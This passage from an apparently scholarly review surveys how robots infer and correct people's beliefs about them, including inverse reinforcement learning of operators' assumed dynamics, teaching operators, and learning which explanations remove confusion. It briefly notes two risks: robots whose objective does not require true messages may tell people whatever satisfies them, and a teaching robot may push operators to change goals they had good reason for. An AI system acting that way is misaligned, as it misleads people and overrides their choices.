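where h₁ and h₂ are the estimated costs of continuing after each answer. If "yes" leaves nothing to explain and "no" leaves three facts, the question costs 3 when γ = 1, which is no better than explaining straight away. With γ = 0.5 it costs 1.5, and the robot asks.

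Keeping the explanation short in this way may leave the commander with other false beliefs. The book acknowledges that this could count as lying by omission, though people also select which reasons to give. Another difficulty is that asking commanders whether they knew about the collapse tells them about it, and one who is embarrassed not to have known may say yes.

### Asking through small planning tasks

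In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) give the person a small planning problem and infer the belief from the answer, instead of asking about it outright. In their example, someone used to an older robot starts working with Fetch, which must tuck its arm and lower its torso before moving. The person may know both requirements, only one or neither, so there are four candidate models.

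The robot could ask the person how it should get from room A to room B. "Just move" would suggest that the person knows of neither requirement. But "tuck, then move" is ambiguous. Tucking also lowers the torso in this version of the example, so that plan would look best both to someone who knows of both requirements and to someone who knows only about the arm.

Grover and colleagues deal with such ambiguities by isolating one belief at a time. The robot describes a situation in which its torso is already lowered and asks for a plan again. Now "tuck, then move" means the person thinks the arm must be tucked, and "move" means they don't. The robot can also propose the plan "move" and ask whether it would work, which needs only a yes or a no. In general, the question has to involve a task that requires the uncertain action, in a situation where every other uncertain requirement is already met.

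The robot has to ask one question per uncertain belief, unless it can combine several beliefs in a task where each possible set of them leads to a different plan. In tests on four standard planning domains, combining beliefs saved few questions. Four uncertain beliefs took 3.7 or 3.8 questions on average, and ten took about 9.4. The robot can't do much better with yes-or-no answers, since ten uncertain beliefs give 1,024 candidate models and each answer can at best halve that number. The person can reveal more by giving a full plan, but in about half the questions the robot only asked them to check one.

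The correct planning model supplied the answers in these tests, so the tests don't show how well people would cope. The method also assumes that the person always finds the best plan. Someone who adds an unnecessary tuck out of habit would appear to believe it was required. This is a serious worry because the researchers in the earlier map experiment suspected that participants often couldn't work out the best route. Checking a proposed plan is less demanding, but the true model still has to be among the candidates.

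### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the person's time just as a superfluous fact does. Suppose that hearing a fact costs the person t, answering a question costs q, and a "yes" would spare them n facts. If p is the probability that they say "no" and need the facts anyway, asking first is cheaper when

q < (1 − p) · n · t

Asking whether a person knows a single fact is rarely worthwhile. "Do you know that the path has collapsed?" takes as long to hear as "The path has collapsed", and it needs a reply. If a "yes" would let the robot skip three facts, and a question takes as long as stating one fact, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a "no" is below two thirds.

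By this measure, the conditional explanation makes better use of questions, because the robot asks only about beliefs that affect the current plan. Grover and colleagues' method tries to identify the whole model, including beliefs that may never matter, and it requires the person to make up a plan, which takes more effort than answering yes or no. Their method makes more sense before a long collaboration, when the robot can use the answers many times, than in the middle of a rescue.

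## Inferring an operator's beliefs from the controls

People reveal more about M_h^R when they steer a robot than when they do a task themselves, which reveals little. An operator chooses each command according to what they think the robot will do in response, and that expectation is part of M_h^R. Someone who keeps overshooting the target with a robot arm may be clumsy, or may think the arm stops faster than it does.

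Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their actions, usually assume that people choose nearly the best action and that any remaining error is random. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, suggested that an operator's apparent mistakes may be sensible given a false belief about the machine's dynamics, the rules by which it responds to commands. Their method estimates that belief from a record of the operator's commands.

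### Fitting a belief to the commands

Suppose an operator has to move a robot arm 10 cm and gives a command of 10 units, but the arm moves only 4 cm. If they expected to reach the target with that command, they must have thought that each unit moves the arm 1 cm, when the actual distance is 0.4 cm. To infer this, an observer has to know where the operator was aiming and assume that the operator chose a good command given their beliefs.

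Real control tasks take many steps and people aren't perfectly consistent, so Reddy and colleagues use probabilities. In state s, the operator chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), summed over all available actions a′

Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the reward the operator expects from taking it and carrying on from there. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the operator takes the better one about 73% of the time. The operator's beliefs enter through a second equation:

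Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the next state s′ drawn from T(s′|s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ makes later rewards count for less, and V(s′) is the value of being in the next state, calculated from the values of the actions available there. T gives the probability of each next state, so it represents how the operator thinks the machine responds. Inverse reinforcement learning normally uses the machine's true dynamics for T and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead gave people tasks with a known R and solved for T.

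Ordinary training on the record wouldn't work, because it contains the states that followed each command and not the ones the operator expected. The program instead looks for the T that makes the recorded commands most probable, by minimising

−Σ log π_i(a|s), summed over all training tasks i and all recorded commands

while requiring the second equation to hold in every task. Each task has its own rewards and values, but they all share one T. In continuous problems, the program can't check the equation at every state, so it samples some states and adds a penalty wherever the equation fails.

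The method trains on several tasks because T is the same in all of them. If the operator steered towards only one target, every command could be explained by the operator believing that any action would lead straight there. That belief couldn't also explain commands aimed at other targets. The method can in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct dynamics too hard to learn.

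One of their simulations uses a mistake that real people make, underestimating inertia. The simulated user moves a point towards a target with four arrow keys. The keys control acceleration, but the user thinks they control velocity and that the point has no inertia, so the point swings back and forth around the target or flies out of bounds. The program recovered both false beliefs from the user's commands. A robot could explain errors this specific in a sentence. However, the program had 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, far more than most people would provide.

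### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the order varied between participants.

Without assistance, participants often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game, and so weaker forces and slower motion. The participants' commands would have been closer to optimal in that slower game.

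The assistance left this belief alone and changed how the lander responded. The program used the fitted model, T_φ, to predict where the player expected the lander to go next, and chose the action that would come closest to taking it there:

a_t = arg min D_KL(T_φ(s′|s_t, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′|s_t, a)), taken over all available actions a

Here a_h is the player's command, T_real is the real dynamics, and D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. This is similar to choosing an explicable plan, but one movement at a time.

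With assistance, participants landed successfully far more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33; p < 0.0001 for both). They performed 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them stabilise the craft. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These results show that the assistance helped, but are weaker evidence that T_φ describes what people believed. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, and nobody played a version that was slower but otherwise unchanged. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. Telling such a player that the lander falls quickly wouldn't help.

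For each new participant, the program used a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted games rather than their own. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each participant's own games and got the same result. The participants may have shared a misconception, or the method may have been too coarse to detect differences in their beliefs. It considered only 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, and game speed mattered much more than the other six.

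### When a belief looks like a preference

If the observer doesn't know where the arm's operator is aiming, the 10-unit command has at least two explanations. The operator may want to move the arm 10 cm and think each unit moves it 1 cm, or they may want to move it 4 cm and know how far each unit moves it. In general, an action's value depends on both R and T, so different combinations of wants and beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

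Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to estimate people's preferences and their beliefs about a robot from their ratings of its behaviour. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids hardwood floors because it gets stuck on them. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, even though they would have approved had they known.

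Their method assumes that people rate a robot by comparing its actions with what they would have expected it to do. For a demonstration with n steps, the predicted rating is

γ̃ = γ_max · [π̃(a₁|s₁) × … × π̃(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n)

where γ_max is the highest possible rating and π̃ is the probability of each action under the person's estimated wants and beliefs. If a robot takes two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 60% of the maximum. The program starts with a prior distribution over what the person wants and another over what they believe, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

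In one simulation, the person thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. The method recovered this belief along with the person's preferences. Two other methods, which assumed the person understood the robot correctly, inferred nearly the opposite preferences.

Gong and Zhang also ran an online study about a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, it can use an umbrella to stay dry, but this makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot and twelve rated a mobile robot. People expected the humanoid to spill more often (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made it less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The method inferred both differences from ratings of seven demonstrations per robot. When the researchers made it assume that people knew each robot's true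 dynamics, it inferred that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. The groups were too small to show how accurately the method would estimate one person's beliefs.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of wants and beliefs may still fit the same ratings, and that learning the beliefs too makes this problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can deduce an irrational person's preferences from behaviour without further assumptions, but Gong and Zhang argue that this applies only when the way people turn wants and beliefs into behaviour is also unknown. They avoid the problem by assuming the rating formula, so their estimates depend on whether people really rate robots that way. Reddy and colleagues had the same difficulty in simulation. An algorithm that learned rewards and dynamics together did better than chance, but much worse than one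 that first learned the dynamics from tasks with known rewards.

A randomised trial confirms that false beliefs affect the feedback people give. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), 211 people helped plan routes for a game character who wanted a cookie and had to avoid falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. Participants then chose between routes, corrected routes, and placed obstacles to interrupt the character's plans. They never saw the character carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

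People who thought the edges were dangerous favoured routes further away from them, although the goal was the same for everyone. A robot that assumed everyone understood the ground might mistake this caution for a preference for longer routes. The instructions changed how dangerous people thought the edges were, which shifted their feedback by about 0.59 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.33 on icy ones. The researchers found no evidence that this effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing ratings with corrections, for example, may not solve the problem. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measure of belief didn't capture, perhaps partly because that measure was a single rating of how likely the character was to slip.

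A false belief does more harm when it changes behaviour more. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often their movements would go astray. The inferred rewards were only slightly wrong when this belief barely affected what people did. But a planner can't infer such a belief from control data, because it has so little effect on behaviour.

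### Operators who learn

Reddy and colleagues assume that the operator's beliefs stay the same. This is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it unintuitive, but a beginner learns from every attempt. If the arm's operator commands 20 units the next time they need to move it 10 cm, they now seem to think that each unit moves it 0.5 cm, which is much closer to the truth.

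Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model this process of learning. They describe the operator's current belief with a set of numbers, θ_H, which might include how strongly the robot responds to commands. After each step, the belief changes according to

θ_H^(t+1) = f_L(θ_H^0, x^(0:t+1), u_H^(0:t))

where θ_H^0 is the initial belief, x^(0:t+1) is every state so far, including the latest outcome, and u_H^(0:t) is every command the operator has given. The function f_L is the operator's way of learning. Psychologists have proposed various forms for it, such as Bayesian updating, but Tian and colleagues estimate it from recordings of people using an unfamiliar robot. They choose the initial belief and the learning function that maximise

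Σ log P(u_H^t | x^t; θ_H^t), summed over all recordings and time steps

The recordings don't include anyone's beliefs. As in the earlier method, the researchers assume each command is close to the best one given what the operator believes at the time.

Solving this exactly would take too long, because each change in belief creates a new control problem. Tian and colleagues simplify the robot's motion to a linear equation, x^(t+1) = Ax^t + Bu_H^t, and assume that the operator's costs grow with the square of their effort and of their distance from the target. A standard formula then gives the best command for any belief. This simplification limits the beliefs the method can represent to a few numbers, such as the entries of A and B. The researchers represent the learning function with a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, so it can take almost any form.

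Once the robot can predict how an operator learns, it can plan actions that teach them. It treats the operator's belief as part of the state of the world and tries to maximise the sum over time of

−‖θ_H − θ\*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ\* describes the robot's true dynamics and u is the command it carries out, an equal mix of the operator's command and its own. The first term penalises false beliefs and the second penalises interference. Early interference can be worthwhile if it corrects the operator's belief sooner. Whereas Reddy and colleagues made the machine fit the operator's belief, this method tries to make the belief fit the machine, as an explanation would.

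In simulations, the teaching robot corrected operators' beliefs much faster than a robot that left them to learn alone, and about as fast as one given the true learning function. It usually stopped interfering once the belief was accurate enough, but it had to keep exaggerating discrepancies for a simulated arm operator who ignored small ones.

The same approach can change what an operator wants. In another simulation, an operator wants to put an object in a tray but hasn't noticed that the tray is too full. A robot that assumes the operator's goal is fixed doesn't push hard enough to change it, and eventually gives up and follows the operator's commands. A robot that models how the operator learns intervenes more at the start and needs to help less later. Tian and colleagues assume here that the robot knows best, so it would try to change the operator's mind even if they had a good reason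 for choosing that tray.

An experiment tested the teaching method on a real robot arm, which people steered by pointing a finger at a webcam. Participants had to guide the arm around four targets in a diamond pattern while software made it tend to drift in one direction. Twelve people provided recordings for the learning model, and ten others took part in the experiment. Each of the ten completed three trials of about a minute with a version of the arm that used teaching and three with a version that didn't.

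With teaching, participants' commands were significantly closer to the best ones (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot initially exaggerated its drift, which made it easier to notice. However, the robot blended its own commands with the participants' throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have steered alone afterwards.

Participants didn't feel that their performance had improved (p = 0.689) or that they understood the robot's physics any better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the trials were too short for people to notice a difference. Or people may have adjusted their movements without forming a belief they could put into words. In that case, θ_H might predict their next command well but poorly predict what would surprise them in a written plan.

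The learning function was an average across the twelve people who provided recordings, so it may not suit someone who learns differently. Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have some other bias, such as caring too little about the future, the fitted model will compensate by misrepresenting how they learn. The robot could then influence them in unintended ways.

### Measuring mismatch when people teach robots

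People who teach robots need to understand how they learn as well as how they move. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, measure misunderstandings by comparing what a teacher meant to teach with what the robot learned. Their virtual robot has to solve a puzzle similar to Sudoku, with tokens that vary in shape, colour and size. In each round, the teacher shows it three tokens and describes the intended lesson in up to ten words. The robot learns only from the tokens. A language model matches the description to a list of concepts, and the mismatch score for round d is

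S_d = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

If the robot learns nothing, the score is 1. A teacher who means to show "large tokens" but presents three small ones also scores 1, because the robot learns "small".

The formula doesn't penalise teachers when the robot misses some of the concepts they intended, as long as it learns at least one. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher intends to show different shapes and colours, but two of the tokens are circles, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, since the teacher intended everything the robot learned. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5.

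To follow a teacher over time, Richter and colleagues average the scores from all rounds so far:

S_cum,d = [S_d + (d − 1) · S_cum,d−1] / d

This average describes the teacher's whole record better than their current understanding, so it is slow to reflect improvement. A teacher who scored 1 in each of the first ten rounds and 0 in each of the next ten would still average 0.5, despite making no errors in the second half of the session.

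In a study with 150 people and up to 25 rounds each, one group received feedback based on this average. A second group was told only whether the robot had learned something, and a third received neither kind of feedback. The three groups' teaching scores averaged 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88, or about 81%, 73% and 68% of the maximum. The first group's advantage over the second was only just significant on a one-sided test. As in the robot arm study, people performed better without feeling that they understood more. Those who received the mismatch feedback rated the correctness of their mental model of the robot at 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The study covered a single session, and Richter and colleagues say the long-term effects remain unclear.

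Teachers can also be wrong about when a robot learns. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely learning is tied to teaching. It runs from robots that never update their knowledge, through those that update once after the teaching ends or at intervals during it, to those that update continuously. Some systems combine several of these schedules. The researchers placed 20 earlier papers on the scale twice, once for when the robot actually learned and once for when it would have appeared to learn.

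The two positions sometimes differed greatly. Some robots learned nothing but used scripted movements or shifts of gaze that made them look responsive. Their teachers exaggerated actions and adjusted their timing to help, although none of this affected the robot's later behaviour. However, the review's account of what teachers perceived is inferred from how each robot displayed its learning, which is less direct than asking teachers when they thought the robot had learned.

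A teacher's behaviour during a session also reflects both their initial beliefs and their reactions to the robot. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) argues that variation in how people teach can reveal their mental models, but that their reactions to the robot mask their intuitive approach. It therefore examines which teaching decisions people favour when observing robot learners. Tian and colleagues try to separate initial beliefs from reactions by estimating an initial belief and a learning function, but they estimate both from recordings of people reacting to a robot.

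### People who only watch

An onlooker gives no commands, so a program can't infer their beliefs this way. The passenger alarmed by a sharp lane change never touches the wheel, and the search-and-rescue commander may see only a route on a map. Onlookers may still learn from what they see, but a robot couldn't check whether a learning function fitted to operators also described onlookers. Watching may also fail to correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person might stop a robot from ever attempting the action that would prove the person wrong.

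Even an operator's commands mainly reveal beliefs about how the machine responds. They may not show whether the operator knows that a corridor is blocked or knows what the robot plans to do next. The people in the coffee study were onlookers too, and Gong and Zhang could estimate their beliefs only by asking them for ratings.

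## Learning from labels which explanations remove confusion: the warehouse robot

Someone who only watches a robot gives no commands, but can still say which of its actions seemed odd. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) uses these judgements to train a robot to predict whether a person who has heard certain messages will expect a given step. The robot then uses the predictions to choose its explanations, without working out what the person believes.

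Their example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes from racks to a dispatch chute. It recharges at a docking station, where it must also take fragile boxes for inspection. A new part-time employee doesn't know about the inspections, so they don't understand why the robot sometimes turns away from the chute.

Even if the robot asks the employee to point out the odd action, it still has to predict which message would resolve the confusion, because the employee may need a fact about something else. Suppose the robot has gone to the station to recharge, and the employee thinks its battery is full. Telling them that the station recharges batteries won't help, because their mistake is about the battery.

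### The labelling model

The robot plans with a Markov decision process, a model in which actions can have uncertain outcomes and each step earns a reward. A step is a triple ⟨s, a, s′⟩ of a state, an action and the next state. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. The designer writes a list of messages, each true in M^R, for example that the robot slips a quarter of the time on grey cells.

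Sreedharan and colleagues want a function that labels each step as expected (1) or not expected (0), given the messages the person has received:

L(⟨s, a, s′⟩, 𝓔) = 1 if an optimal policy of M_h^R + 𝓔 could produce the step, and 0 otherwise

Here 𝓔 is the set of messages. The robot can't calculate L because it doesn't have M_h^R, so it learns an approximation, the labelling model L̂, from people's answers. In one training example, a person who has read the message about slipping watches the robot move right from cell (1, 2) to cell (2, 2). The example consists of the step, the message and the person's label.

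Zhang and colleagues had already trained a model on people's labels to score how expected a plan is, but it didn't include explanations. Including them lets the robot predict how a person will react to an explanation it hasn't given yet. The person only has to notice when something surprises them. They don't need to be able to do the task or to share the robot's rewards, as Reddy and colleagues' operators did.

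A robot could avoid learning by planning for every model a person might hold, but Sreedharan and colleagues argue in the book that such a general model is unlikely to produce short explanations.

### Choosing what to say

Once it has L̂, the robot looks for the set of messages that minimises

C(𝓔) + α · Σ [1 − L̂(⟨s, a, s′⟩, 𝓔)], summed over all steps the person has watched

C(𝓔) is the cost of the messages, and the sum counts the steps the person would still find unexpected. The weight α sets how many messages it is worth sending to remove one unexpected step.

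Suppose the employee watches the robot take a fragile box to the station, four steps of the detour look odd, and each message carries a penalty of 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Messages | Cost | Steps still unexpected | Total, α = 0.2 | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | **0.8** | 2 | 8 |
| This box is fragile | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Fragile boxes need inspection at the station | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | **1.5** | 3 |
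| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| All seven messages on the list | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With α = 0.2 the robot sends no message and leaves the employee puzzled. With α = 0.5 it sends the message about inspections, and with α = 2 it sends both messages. The book also describes a stricter option for a designer who won't accept any confusion, which is to require that no step remains unexpected. The robot would then send both messages whatever the value of α.

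Penalizing unexpected steps makes sense if surprise makes people want an explanation. The survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* supports that link. Thirty-three people read about a kitchen robot doing unexpected things, and each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by 3.3.

The objective covers only behaviour that the person has seen. If the robot didn't slip, it needn't explain slipping, whereas explaining the whole policy would mean justifying what it does in situations that rarely arise. The training steps also come only from the robot's optimal policy, which makes them easy to collect because the researchers don't need to find a balanced sample of sensible and strange plans. But L̂ is then trained without examples of other routes, so the robot can't rely on it to find a plan that people would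 have expected without an explanation.

### Simulated users

Sreedharan and colleagues first checked whether a simple program could learn L from consistent labels. They used three small grid worlds: Taxi (a cab collects and delivers passengers), Four Rooms (the robot has to reach a goal) and the warehouse. In each test, they simulated a user by changing three randomly chosen parameters of the robot's model, such as the position of a box, the chance of slipping or the penalty for a step. There was one message for each parameter that could differ.

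The robot then followed its optimal policy from a random starting point. The program gave the simulated user a random set of messages and corrected the matching parameters. It then labelled every step, marking a step as unexpected if, in the corrected model, the action wasn't optimal or the outcome was impossible.

Sreedharan and colleagues trained a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple questions, on these labels. Its inputs were the state, the action and the messages given. It had 900 training examples and 100 test examples in Four Rooms and the warehouse, but only about 220 and 28 in Taxi, because every new set of messages there required solving another planning problem. After 20 such tests in each world, they concluded that a simple tree could easily model how explanations change the labels.

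In each case, the training and test labels came from the same simulated user, which responded consistently and never forgot a message. The simulations therefore show that the function is simple enough to learn, at least in small worlds, but not whether a tree trained on some people would predict the reactions of others.

### Thirty-eight people and a fragile box

In the user study, Sreedharan and colleagues addressed a narrower version of that question, whether people with similar backgrounds react to explanations consistently enough for a program to learn from them. They recruited 45 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a robot with a full battery carrying a fragile box.

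Before the robot moved, participants learned four facts: it can't pass through racks, it goes to Station 1 when its battery is low, a green sign means the battery is full, and it has to take the shortest route to its goal. They practised applying these facts in a short test. Everyone therefore had grounds to find the detour odd, since a robot with a full battery had no apparent reason to go to the station.

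Each participant then watched eight runs and labelled the steps. They saw the first run without any explanation, then read the seven messages in random order, one before each remaining run.

The researchers removed the data from seven people who found nothing odd in the first run. A decision tree trained on the labels from the other 38 scored 0.935 on average in ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the tree on each part after training it on the other nine.

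The tree predicted that people would find the visit to the station unexpected without an explanation, but would accept it after reading just one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at Station 1. A search through models would have included a second message, that this box is fragile, because it assumes that people learn only what the robot tells them. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that participants inferred the second fact, since a robot that explains its detour by mentioning fragile boxes is presumably carrying one.

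This result is attractive because a planner with a perfect hand-written model would have missed the shorter explanation. However, it is the tree's prediction, and the researchers didn't test it on new people. With seven messages in random order, only about five or six of the 38 participants would have read the inspection message first. Everyone else had already seen at least one other message, possibly the one about the box.

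The label also doesn't record what people inferred. Someone may accept the detour because they concluded that the box is fragile, or because any mention of the station sounds like a good enough reason, and the method treats both cases the same. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require messages to be true, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that such a robot may end up saying whatever people find satisfying.

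The tree also predicted that people would accept slips without an explanation. Few participants saw a slip before reading that one could happen, but most of those who did weren't bothered. In the study, a slip only tilted the picture of the robot and didn't affect its route. A slip that sent the box across the floor might have needed an explanation.

### What the score of 0.935 means

People expect most steps in a robot's journey, so a program can score well by always answering "expected". In the conference version of *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, about 7% of the labels in a random test sample were "unexpected". On that sample, such a program would have been right about 93% of the time while ignoring the messages. The paper doesn't report this comparison. If the other labels were similar, the tree, which scored 0.935, was barely more accurate than that program.

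The conference version also gives a precision of 0.9637 and a recall of 0.9568 for the sample, but doesn't specify which label they refer to. If they refer to "expected", the tree correctly labelled about 890 of the roughly 930 expected steps in every 1,000. In that case, it also labelled about 34 of the 70 unexpected steps as expected, so it caught only around half of the steps that need explaining. If the figures refer to "unexpected", the tree was almost perfect on this sample, which is hard to reconcile with its average score. They could also be averages over both labels, in which case the tree was right about 96% of the time.

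The tree's prediction for the station visit changed with the messages, so it did learn something that the constant answer would miss. For choosing explanations, accuracy on the few unexpected steps matters far more than overall accuracy. A more useful test would have measured how many of those steps the tree identified, and how often it correctly predicted that a message would change somebody's label.

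The researchers don't mention keeping each participant's labels together when they divided the data. There are 35 possible sets of three messages, so after three messages each of the 38 participants had usually read a combination that few or no others had. If some of a person's steps were in the training data and the rest in the test data, the tree could link the combination to that person's habits and use them to predict the rest. The score may therefore overstate how well the tree would predict a new person's reactions.

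Repetition could also explain the change in labels. Participants received a message before every run except the first, so those who had read more messages had also watched the robot more often. By the sixth run, a person may expect the detour because the robot keeps making it. A comparison group that watched all eight runs without messages would have separated the effect of the messages from the effect of repetition.

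Removing seven people, 16% of those recruited, also made the task easier. A real robot would meet such people too. They may have been inattentive or may have assumed that the robot had a good reason. A labelling model trained without them would overestimate how many people are confused, so the robot would explain too much. Sreedharan and colleagues expect fewer such cases among experts or people with a stake in the robot's success.

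The tree identified steps partly by their coordinates in this warehouse. If the manager moved the station, labels collected for the old layout would be little use. With a hand-written M_h^R, the same change would require editing only one fact.

### The assumptions behind the method

Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the order of the messages doesn't matter and that the people who provide labels have models similar to the target user's. The conference version also assumes that the robot's view of the task is at least as detailed as the person's and that the two share some vocabulary.

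The assumption about order is reasonable for separate facts about a model, although people may forget early messages or interpret later ones differently because of them. The study varied the order, but the tree's inputs recorded only which messages a person had read.

The method also assumes that people judge a step from the current state alone. But an employee who thinks the robot should visit two places would need to remember where it has already been. The researchers simulated such an employee and reported 80% accuracy with a model that labels whole sequences.

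The assumption that users are alike is the hardest to defend outside an experiment. The researchers made it true by teaching everyone the same facts. In a real warehouse, an engineer and a new employee might react differently to the same detour, and a labelling model trained on both might predict an average reaction that fits neither. Sreedharan and colleagues proposed dividing users into groups and did so in a later study.

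### Sorting people by the explanations they need

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, argue that learning a new model for every user would take too much of each person's time, and that questioning people could change what they believe. They assume instead that people fall into a limited number of types. A cooking robot might meet novices, intermediate cooks and experts. The robot doesn't know the types in advance, and users can't be expected to know their own type.

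The main example is a rescue robot that takes a victim to a shelter, passing obstacles and earning extra rewards for useful actions along the way. Each of the five types of supervisor is wrong about two things, usually one action and one obstacle. Type E supervisors think that refuelling is unnecessary and that a puddle could break the robot. Type B supervisors see no point in picking up the first-aid kit and think the robot shouldn't cross a fence.

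The program first sorts a group of observers into types:

1. It asks each observer whether they would expect certain steps if they had received certain messages, and trains a separate labelling model on their answers.
2. It uses that model to find the smallest set of messages that would make every step the observer labelled look expected. For a type E supervisor, this should be the facts about refuelling and puddles.
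3. It writes the set as a row of ones and zeros, one for each possible message, and groups observers whose rows are similar.
4. It repeats the grouping with one group, two groups and so on. Each time, it counts how often members of the same group gave different labels to the same step after the same messages.
5. It chooses the number of groups after which these disagreements stop falling sharply, and trains one labelling model on all the data from each group.

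The program therefore groups people who need the same explanations, even if their beliefs differ in ways that never affect what they see. In one simulation, set in Four Rooms, it merged two of the four types because neither type's false beliefs made any step look odd. It found the correct groups in all the other simulations.

When the robot meets a new person, it starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every step. If b_k(t) is the probability of type t after k steps, the next value is

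b_k+1(t) = (1/Z) · b_k(t) · Π P_t(l_i | τ_i, 𝓔), multiplied over all steps watched so far

Here l_i is the person's label for step τ_i, P_t is the probability that someone of type t would give that label, and Z makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to types B and E, and refuelling would surprise 90% of type E but 10% of type B. (These numbers are also invented.) If the person says refuelling was unexpected, the probability of type E rises from 50% to 90%.

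The robot can also learn by withholding a message that only type E needs, because the person's next label will show whether they belong to that type. It has to weigh this information against the confusion that withholding the message may cause. Soni and colleagues treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning model in which part of the state, here the person's type, is hidden.

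The update can count the same evidence more than once, because the person labels all the steps so far in each round and the formula treats every label as independent evidence. If the person leaves the label for refuelling unchanged in the next round, the probability of type E rises from 90% to almost 99%, although nobody has learned anything new. A robot that becomes certain too early may take longer to notice that it has misjudged someone.

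In simulations, inferring the user's type was still much better than ignoring it. In the rescue task, when messages and unexpected steps had equal costs, a robot that knew the user's type had an average cost of 1.73. The average was 0.93 higher for a robot that had to infer the type and 12.06 higher for one that used a single labelling model for everybody.

Soni and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people. Each participant read a task description containing the false beliefs of one type, then labelled the robot's steps. Half received personalised explanations, and the other half received conformant ones, meant to satisfy all five types at once.

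| | Personalised | Conformant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 100.85 | 120.48 | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score (out of 4) | 3.45 | 2.6 | 0.024 |

Participants given the conformant explanations found more steps unexpected, even though those explanations should have covered everyone's false beliefs. They may have missed or forgotten the important messages among the unnecessary ones, which would support the case for saying less. But the groups were small, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three hypotheses.

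The study tested whether a robot could recognise a type and benefit from doing so, but not whether real people fall into types. The researchers assigned the types, assumed the sorting had worked perfectly and trained the labelling models on about 1,000 labels from each of three simulated observers per type. Even the smaller simulations used 100 to 300 labels per observer. A real person would have to answer that many hypothetical questions and would learn the facts from them, like the commander asked about the collapsed path.

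The robot could also misjudge someone who belongs to none of the types. The formula always divides the probability among the types it has, so the robot could become confident in the closest one even if it fits poorly. Soni and colleagues hoped to remove the restriction to a fixed set of types in later work.

### Recent work on adapting and testing explanations

Several newer systems also adapt explanations to a user's hidden state, but mostly change how the robot explains something. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, use a POMDP to choose the level of detail, tone and format of an explanation that a language model then writes. The designers define the user profiles by hand: AI expert, finance or administration specialist, and non-expert. For each option, the system estimates the chance that someone with that profile will accept the explanation as

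(accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

After three acceptances and one rejection, the estimate is 4/6, or about 67%. In the warehouse, such feedback might show that new employees like short, casual explanations, but not that they haven't heard about the inspections. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) similarly gives a language model a memory of the user so that it can adjust the level of detail, but leaves the effect on users to future research.

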